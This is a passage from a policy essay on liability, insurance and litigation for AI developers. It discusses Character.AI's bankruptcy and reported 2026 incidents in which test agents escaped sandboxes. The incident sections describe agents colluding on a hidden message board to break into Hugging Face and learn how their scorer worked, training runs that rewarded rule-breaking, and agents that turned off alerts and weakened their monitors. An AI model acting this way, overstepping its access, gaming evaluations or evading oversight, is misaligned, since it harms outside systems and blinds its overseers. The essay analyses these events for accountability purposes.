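It is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island, happened in 1979, 22 years after the Act passed, and the industry founded its institute only afterwards. The federal regulator decided that the accident was not an extraordinary event as the Act defined it, so the strict liability rule did not apply. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far less than the cap. The government also licensed and inspected every commercial reactor throughout this period, so insurers never had to keep them safe on their own.

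Japan chose unlimited liability, but when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, its owner, Tepco, had only 120 billion yen of cover for the site. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen. The state provided the money to keep Tepco going and took control of the company. This supports Trout's view that a cap on liability costs victims little if the company could not have paid more, and that compulsory insurance can leave them better off.

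The level of the cap matters a great deal, however. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make AI developers more careful, and would mostly make them do less. But for the developer worth $500 billion, a $200 billion cap would cut the expected payment for the disaster from $500 million to $200 million, and a cap at the nuclear level of $16 billion would cut it to $16 million. By Trout's own reasoning, the cap must be well above what the developer owns, so a fixed figure could become too low as developers grew richer.

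### What insurers sell and what they leave out

AI insurers offer far less than $20 billion of cover. Start-ups such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have offered policies for AI failures with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 1.5% of a $20 billion accident.

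Other insurers have been pulling back. New standard clauses that took effect in January 2026 let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses come from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business cover. The wholesaler whose agent broke into the dental practice's server might find that its ordinary policy no longer covered the claim.

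Insurers worry most about many customers having losses at the same time. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, and the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never have more than 140. It can charge each company a little over $10,000. But if all 10,000 companies use the same model and a faulty update would hit them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Its average annual payout is the same, but it now needs $10 billion in reserve and has to charge for holding it.

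A law requiring insurance would keep a system off the market if no insurer would cover it at a price the developer could afford. Weil regards this as an advantage, because the developer would have to convince somebody with money at stake that the risk was acceptable. But insurers might refuse to cover a safe system because they lacked data about it, or accept a small premium for one they did not understand.

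### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, is a small example of a developer facing claims with little money to pay them. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets and the settlement of its debts. In a court filing, it estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

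Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that the news site 404 Media found in the chief executive's declaration to the court. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company named legal costs among the causes, but it would probably have needed new money even without any lawsuits.

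The lawsuits made that money harder to find. Before the filing, the company's banker approached 28 possible partners or buyers. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026) reports that they liked the product and its users, but the legal and regulatory claims put them off. So liability was already lowering the price the owners could get for their company before victims had collected any damages.

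In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle five families' lawsuits over harm to their children. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that more recent court papers show the settlements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI went bankrupt. The amounts are not public. Suppose lenders and bankruptcy costs left $30 million for ordinary creditors, who were owed $75 million. A family with a $5 million settlement would get $2 million. It might still collect the rest from Google, because one defendant's bankruptcy does not by itself release the others.

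Much of the company's value had gone elsewhere by then. In 2024 Google hired its founders and licensed its technology, reportedly for about $2.7 billion, much of which went to buy out investors. Garcia sued less than three months later. In 2026 Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the technology. It also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The families have no claim on those salaries. Attorneys general from 41 states complained that the hiring had made it harder for anyone else to bid.

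Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that Disney also made the company complete the deal through bankruptcy, citing the company's shrinking cash and legal risks. A bankruptcy court can sell assets free of many old claims against the seller. The judge allowed the sale process to start but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. According to National Law Review, no such release would protect Disney from claims over its own future products. States can still seek orders to stop harmful conduct during a bankruptcy, though they generally cannot collect a money judgment.

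On 2 December 2026 the company announced that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, would buy its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, alongside the sale of Disney's licence. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that both sales still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing due the following Monday. The next day the attorneys general who opposed the sales asked for a seven-day delay (Geoghegan 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*), so neither sale had closed as of 3 December. Together they would raise $44.7 million, less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities.

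Character Technologies restricted open-ended chats for minors before it went bankrupt. The lawsuits probably contributed, although state investigations and bad publicity also put pressure on the company. A company can respond to the threat of damages and still be unable to pay them. In Shavell's terms, the threat works as long as the company has assets to lose, and Character Technologies' assets were shrinking every month.

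### When nobody is left to sue

A large enough catastrophe could destroy the courts or kill everyone with a claim. The developer would then pay nothing, so it would leave even the $0.5 billion in the example out of its calculations. Its managers would still want to protect their own lives, which is a stronger motive than money for anyone who believes the danger is real. But that motive is weakest in the person it is most important for the law to influence, an overconfident founder who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million.

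Weil replies that liability can act before a catastrophe. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents, while they were still open and the developer could still pay. An insurer would collect its premium before any accident, and could refuse cover if it was not satisfied with its inspectors' findings. A government could also charge developers an annual fee for the risks that private insurers would not take. In the example, a fee of $9.5 billion would make it worthwhile for the developer to buy the $2 billion precaution, provided the government cancelled the fee once the precaution was in place.

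Weil accepts that punitive damages would fail if no smaller accidents came before the catastrophe. Courts might have no earlier case to decide if an AI hid its abilities until it could win, like the one that trades for five years and then seizes everything. The premium and the fee would still apply, but the insurer or the government would have to recognise the danger from inspections alone, because the system would have behaved well until then.

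## Whether developers control the systems they answer for

Liability gives a developer a reason to take more care, but that care protects other people only if it works. If no affordable filter, monitor or training method changed how often an agent broke into other people's computers, even a developer facing bankruptcy could not usefully spend money on preventing break-ins. The breaches of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how well developers can control their agents, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

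### More care or less activity

A driver can cause fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell showed that the two liability rules affect these choices differently. A court hearing a negligence claim considers how carefully the driver drove, but rarely whether the trip was worth making, so the negligence rule gives a careful driver no financial reason to drive less. Strict liability gives him a reason to skip any trip that is worth less to him than the harm he expects it to do.

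Suppose a developer could run four tests of a powerful agent this year, which would be worth $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million to the developer. Each test causes $5 million of harm to outsiders on average, and no known precaution reduces that. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care runs all four tests. It gains $20 million and outsiders lose $20 million. Under strict liability, it runs only the first two, which are worth $14 million and cause $10 million of harm. The harm falls by half because the developer runs fewer tests, though each test is no safer.

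Testing less is also risky, because developers use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A developer that had to pay for accidents during testing but not after release might test less and release sooner. Strict liability would therefore have to cover both.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents can find and use security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its training runs had been getting around both restrictions since May. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

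OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. The agents could already produce the required answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

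OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. One of its teams saw some of the behaviour in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, nine days after the main attack began, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

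The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue.

### Breaches that took longer to find

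On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing. The earliest case dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. According to The Indian Express, it blamed an outside contractor for mistakenly giving the model internet access.

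Another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a publicly listed address. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that the agent had seen non-public statistics but no personal health records. California, which sued OpenAI in November, describes the foreign government data that OpenAI's agents reached as sensitive health information.

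Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Liability can't do much about harm that only the developer knows of. Suppose a developer would owe $1 million in damages if it reported a breach, and outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering the breach if the developer stayed silent. Silence would then cost $100,000 on average. To make silence cost more than reporting, the law would need to add a fine of more than $9 million for concealment on top of the damages.

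OpenAI is still looking for earlier breaches, spending more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organisations. Many of those cases were probably minor. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* describes one kind, which OpenAI calls "agent spam", where agents leave notes on public websites that somebody has to clean up. But outsiders found one of the largest cases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that independent researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by agents on a nearly abandoned German software wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the incident.

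### Unreliable agents or careless testing

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). OpenAI answered that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. OpenAI may be right to object to being singled out, but its answer also supports the view that no developer can yet guarantee what its agents will do.

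The agents' records also support this view. Some agents that came across the message board called the hacking unethical and refused to join. One stopped because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". A developer that watched a few well-behaved copies of a model could therefore be badly wrong about the rest. OpenAI discovered only when it investigated the breach that one of its training runs had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules of their test environment, which may have made them more likely to do it again.

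But OpenAI's account also contains the best evidence that the July breach was preventable. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later tested the model with ChatGPT's instructions and controls, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the missed warnings and gaps in monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

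The claim about monitoring deserves some caution. OpenAI had improved its monitor by studying this incident, so detecting it is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a different kind. A hundredfold improvement may also be too small for a company that runs its agents very often. If one run in 100 led to an attempted break-in without safeguards and one in 10,000 did with them, a million runs with safeguards would still produce 100 attempts.

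Later incidents suggest that greater care has helped but hasn't solved the problem. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained that incident. Around the end of the month, an agent hacked a system belonging to the Australian state of New South Wales. OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, compared with an earlier delay of 84 days. Kwon credited the faster notice to real-time monitoring, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

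The limited damage is weaker evidence of control than it may seem, because it depended partly on the agents' aim, which OpenAI had not chosen. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a test. An agent with the same access and a different aim could have deleted data or shut down services.

Hugging Face would have a reasonable case in negligence, because OpenAI had missed warnings and left tested safeguards switched off. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that in later cases, proving that the defendant could have foreseen such a breach "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (Khaleej Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026).

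### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the day of the alert that led it to the agents. It later restricted access to the research model. In August it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are supposed to halt the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

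The September incident led OpenAI to pause training again. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had agents try to escape its test environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) also mentions the cancellation.

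In Shavell's terms, the monitoring increased care, and the pauses and the shelved release reduced activity. The reduction was modest, since eleven days is 3% of a year, and OpenAI used the time to make its training safe enough to restart.

### Why OpenAI held back

Liability may have had some influence, though only through the fear of future claims. Hugging Face had said it did not intend to sue, and California did not file its case until after OpenAI had resumed training. But by late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The company's lawyers would have known that continuing as before would look terrible in court.

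Regulation put less direct pressure on OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's new law on frontier AI did not require the company to report the breach. OpenAI may still have hoped that acting voluntarily would prevent stricter rules.

OpenAI also had a strong reason to stop the agents even if it owed outsiders nothing, because they had broken into its internal systems. It called the breach a "warning shot" and said that its response had been costly and had delayed research. A company has an interest in describing itself as responsible, but the response did delay research.

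Concern for its reputation probably best explains why OpenAI started telling outsiders about problems sooner. It began stopping its own test runs on the day its security alert came in, but waited until September to tell Australia about a breach it had learned of in August. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. After the prime minister made the breach public and complained about the delay, OpenAI reported the New South Wales case within two days. But its monitoring had also improved by then, which may explain some of the change.

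These motives all grew stronger during the same few months, so they can't be told apart by their timing. The timing also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if its own systems had been safe and nobody had been watching. Comparing developers doesn't help much more. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That is reassuring if the search was thorough, but a developer that searched less carefully would also have less to report.

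### Where a developer's control ends

A developer can change a model or switch it off as long as the model runs only on the developer's computers. The developer loses this power when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and run it where the developer can't see it.

Recalling a product depends on finding it. American carmakers must tell registered owners about a safety defect and offer a free repair, though some owners never bring their cars in. A developer that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer overnight, but one that has published the weights has no list of who holds them. If 100,000 people each have a copy of a dangerous model and 99% of them delete theirs, 1,000 copies remain, and anyone who has one can make more. Liability can influence a developer's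 decision to publish the weights, but it cannot make a later recall work.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses "manufacturer's control" to decide how long a company answers for its product. A manufacturer keeps control while it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. It also controls components and modifications that it supplies or approves. While it has control, it can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale, including one caused by a missing safety update. If another company substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market, that company counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

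These rules suit a hosted model fairly well. They are harder to apply to published weights, because the developer can offer an update but cannot make anyone install it. Under the directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction), a manufacturer should not be liable when an owner fails to install a safety update. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A developer that gave away a model to attract paying customers might not qualify for that exclusion. If a hobbyist retrained the model at home and used it for an attack, the victim could sue him for it, but he would not be a manufacturer and might have no money.

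Manufacturer's control also differs from control over what an agent does. OpenAI could update or delete its research model at any time in July, and the model still attacked Hugging Face. A company that sold such an agent could have full control in the directive's sense without knowing what the agent was doing. The rule makes sense for liability because the company able to fix a product has the best reason to look for faults, but it does not guarantee that the company can find them.

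A developer would lose control of its model if a thief copied the weights. Employees had warned OpenAI for years that too many people could see its internal research documents, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI replied that the shared code store did not contain its models' weights. If someone stole a model and used it to attack a hospital, the hospital might be able to sue the developer for careless security. The Rhode Island and New York bills would probably not help the hospital, because they make the developer pay only if no user intended the harm.

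A model able to resist shutdown would leave the developer with even less control. The July agents didn't go that far, and OpenAI was able to stop them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened the system that monitors them and turned off some of its alerts. The company did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). If an agent copied itself to computers that the developer could not reach, the developer would be in much the same position as one that had published its model's weights. Strict liability could then have prevented the harm only by discouraging the developer from building or running the system.

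### Findings that would settle the dispute

The most useful figure would be how often agents still break out with every safeguard switched on. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 tests, but in ten million they would look more like an ordinary industrial accident rate. If the rate fell towards zero as models became more capable, the breaches of 2026 would look like a failure of testing practice. If it stayed level or rose despite full monitoring, developers would have to rely more on scaling back their work.

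Outsiders would need to check these figures. METR has proposed independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause (The Decoder). The first inquiry into the July breach was much narrower. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied events between 26 June and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In October, METR and Redwood reported that a separate pilot review had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

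Independent searches could also help estimate how many breaches nobody has found. Suppose a developer finds 100 incidents in its own records, and outside researchers find 20, half of which the developer had already found. This suggests that the developer's 100 incidents are about half of the total, which would be about 200. The true number would be higher if the developer and the researchers tended to miss the same well-hidden incidents.

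## How courts and regulators have responded to the 2026 incidents

Outside researchers can only ask a developer for its records, but a court can order it to hand them over. OpenAI is also about as easy a defendant as the law is likely to get, because it has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, can pay damages, and is based in San Francisco. If the legal system could not hold OpenAI to account, it would have little chance against a developer that was bankrupt, anonymous or abroad.

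By mid-November 2026 a nonprofit and the state of California had each sued OpenAI over the attack. No judge had yet decided whether the company broke the law.

### Who can sue when the victim won't

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but its chief executive has said he has no plans to sue. The Indian Express lists others who might, including the company's employees, customers whose data the agents exposed, and shareholders if its value fell. None of them seems to have lost much. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hiring a lawyer to sue would cost the owners of those datasets far more than changing a few passwords.

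Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), told WIRED there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face had not acted. One possible reason is that Hugging Face hosts models that AI developers publish, so a long fight with one of the largest could cost it business. Companies that depend on each other usually keep their agreements, but that dependence can also deter a victim from pursuing an offence.

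### Borrowing the anti-hacking law

LASST, a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice for breaking another law. LASST used this law because the state's anti-hacking statute lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, and LASST did not own one.

A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to use that law. LASST claims that its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna. It held that staff time can count as such a loss if an organisation spends it on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that LASST's staff give briefings on AI safety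 anyway.

The anti-hacking statute applies to anyone who *knowingly* accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. Section 1714.46 bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its agents acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding proof of something they already suspected.

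LASST draws its evidence largely from OpenAI's own technical report and METR's investigation. It alleges that OpenAI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It also alleges that the agents took control of an internal software store on 26 June, and that OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. Within days, the agents built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face.

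If staff shut the store down because they had seen what the agents were doing, restarting so quickly looks careless or worse. Even so, they may have known that the controls on the agents were weak without knowing that the agents would break into another company.

LASST is seeking an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the Unfair Competition Law. Whitmer hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

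The word "knowingly" could weaken such an order. OpenAI says it discovered its agents' part in the July attack only after the attack ended, so an order against knowing access might not have prevented it. The order would also forbid something already illegal, but a judge could punish a breach as contempt of court without a new lawsuit.

OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit". The suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

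### Agents that have a user's permission

OpenAI might hope to benefit from a 5 August ruling in which a federal appeals court sided against Amazon in its case against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's agents had entered customers' private Amazon accounts without identifying themselves to Amazon. The Indian Express reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that this violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the ruling did not finally decide the case.

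The agents in that case were working for human users. A customer who gives an agent her Amazon password and tells it to reorder dog food is entitled to use her own account, even if Amazon objects to the agent. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, used stolen credentials, and nobody entitled to use Hugging Face's servers had given them permission. The ruling is therefore of little help in deciding whether OpenAI had authorisation, and it leaves open how a court would find intent when no human planned the intrusion.

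Many future cases will fall between these two. In the dental example, the wholesaler could authorise its agent's task but could not permit it to use the practice's leaked password.

### California's two claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance.

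Under the first, the state alleges that OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without permission and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI had promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but the state alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and tests, broke its own internal policies, and continued despite having evidence that its containment was inadequate.

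The deception claim avoids the problem of intent that makes LASST's case difficult, because California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not what any agent or engineer meant to do to Hugging Face. But a developer that had promised nothing would not face this claim, so a victory for the state could lead companies to say less about safety.

A public nuisance is something that unreasonably harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This kind of claim suits a cost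 that many people share. If 10,000 companies each spent $5,000 on extra security, the total would be $50 million, but few of them would sue over $5,000.

California has used nuisance law against manufacturers before. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, though the court reduced the number of homes covered. OpenAI can argue that its case is different because that paint was still on the walls, while it has already replaced the test environment its agents escaped from in July. The state points to the escape on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

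### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven

The state also alleges that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27 by the time of the lawsuit. KPBS reports that the higher figure also exceeds the number outside researchers have found.

OpenAI itself reported the larger number to the state, and an agent can escape its restrictions without harming anyone outside, so this gap does not prove that the company hid 53 attacks. OpenAI has also privately notified more than 100 organisations, and Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. Nobody can compare these figures properly until regulators or developers agree on what counts as an incident.

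OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was singling the company out. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, he said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

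The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out would not work as a defense in court. It matters more for policy, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta, whose models also broke into other companies' systems.

California sued OpenAI despite having financial reasons to leave its AI companies alone. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is some evidence against the worry that governments will stop enforcing the law against companies they depend on, although the state would lose much more money by winning an order that drove a company away than by filing a case.

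### Other states, Washington and Australia

Fifteen states have formed a coalition to demand information from OpenAI about the breach and have told it to preserve its records, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The demand to preserve records matters because companies routinely delete old logs, and a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after such a warning.

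At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, accusing them of marketing a dangerous product as safe (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the complaint). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, which is a much broader order than LASST wants. Judges usually fit an injunction to the harm the plaintiff is suing over, so Florida would have to explain why misleading advertisements justify stopping research in California.

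The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Myrow describes the investigation as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Myrow also warns that such investigations can take years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek an order and then fine the company for breaking it.

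Australia's parliament got OpenAI to answer questions in public about the Medicare breach without a lawsuit. California's complaint now includes the intrusions into Australian government websites, so facts that came out in one country can support a case in another. But a parliamentary inquiry cannot award damages or order OpenAI to change its tests. If Australia wanted either, it could sue in an American court. British Columbia has done so over a school shooting that it says OpenAI could have helped prevent by warning the police.

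### Getting the records

These cases may be most valuable for the information they produce. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that discovery in California's suit, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI would have to hand over internal messages and test logs, and its engineers could have to answer questions under oath.

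California could already subpoena documents. The state alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says there were several briefings, which does not directly contradict the allegation. A company that objects to an investigator's subpoena can negotiate for months before a judge gets involved, whereas in a lawsuit a judge can set deadlines from the start and penalise a party that ignores them.

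The public might still see little of this evidence. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential, and some records about hacking would be dangerous to publish. A settlement before trial could also leave most of the documents with the lawyers. California could reduce this problem by refusing to settle unless OpenAI published a full list of incidents.

### Orders to change how a company tests

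Ho says the suit's other possible benefit is that a court could order OpenAI to improve its safeguards. Such an injunction would be binding, unlike the agreement that major AI companies signed at the White House.

An order that no agent may ever break out would be easy to understand, but OpenAI might be able to obey it only by ending the tests. A narrower order could require every test run to stop automatically when the monitor detects an escape. According to the state, that would have ended the September run about two hours sooner. An inspector could check compliance by staging an escape.

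Even a narrow order could fail if the agents interfered with the monitor. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, cites testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents turned off alerts. A judge would need expert help to write and update an order that covered such interference.

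Apple's dispute with the game company Epic shows that courts can enforce such orders, but slowly. In 2021 a federal judge used California's Unfair Competition Law to order Apple to let apps direct customers to other ways of paying. More than three years later, in 2025, she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed the order and referred the matter to prosecutors.

### How large the penalties could be

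California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, so the maximum is in effect $5,000 per violation. OpenAI has said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. The table uses that figure, which is low for 2026, and its last row relies on an assumed number of customers.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
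|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 | 10.5 minutes |
| Each agent in the July attack | 700 | $3.5 million | 1.5 hours |
| Each action recorded in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million | 1.6 days |
| Each customer who read a misleading promise | 1 million | $5 billion | 3 months |

OpenAI spends more than $400,000 a day just on searching for earlier breaches, so a penalty in the first row would not change its plans. A penalty in the last row would be large enough to matter to any company. The total depends much more on how a judge counts violations than on the $2,500, and the deception claim offers the largest count. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted misleading communications one by one.

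Florida's maximum penalty per violation is higher. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* puts it at $10,000 if the violation is wilful, meaning that the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. In both states a judge can impose less than the maximum, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because the main model in the July attack was never for sale. The court might instead estimate what OpenAI saved by leaving out monitoring, or what it gained by finishing its research sooner.

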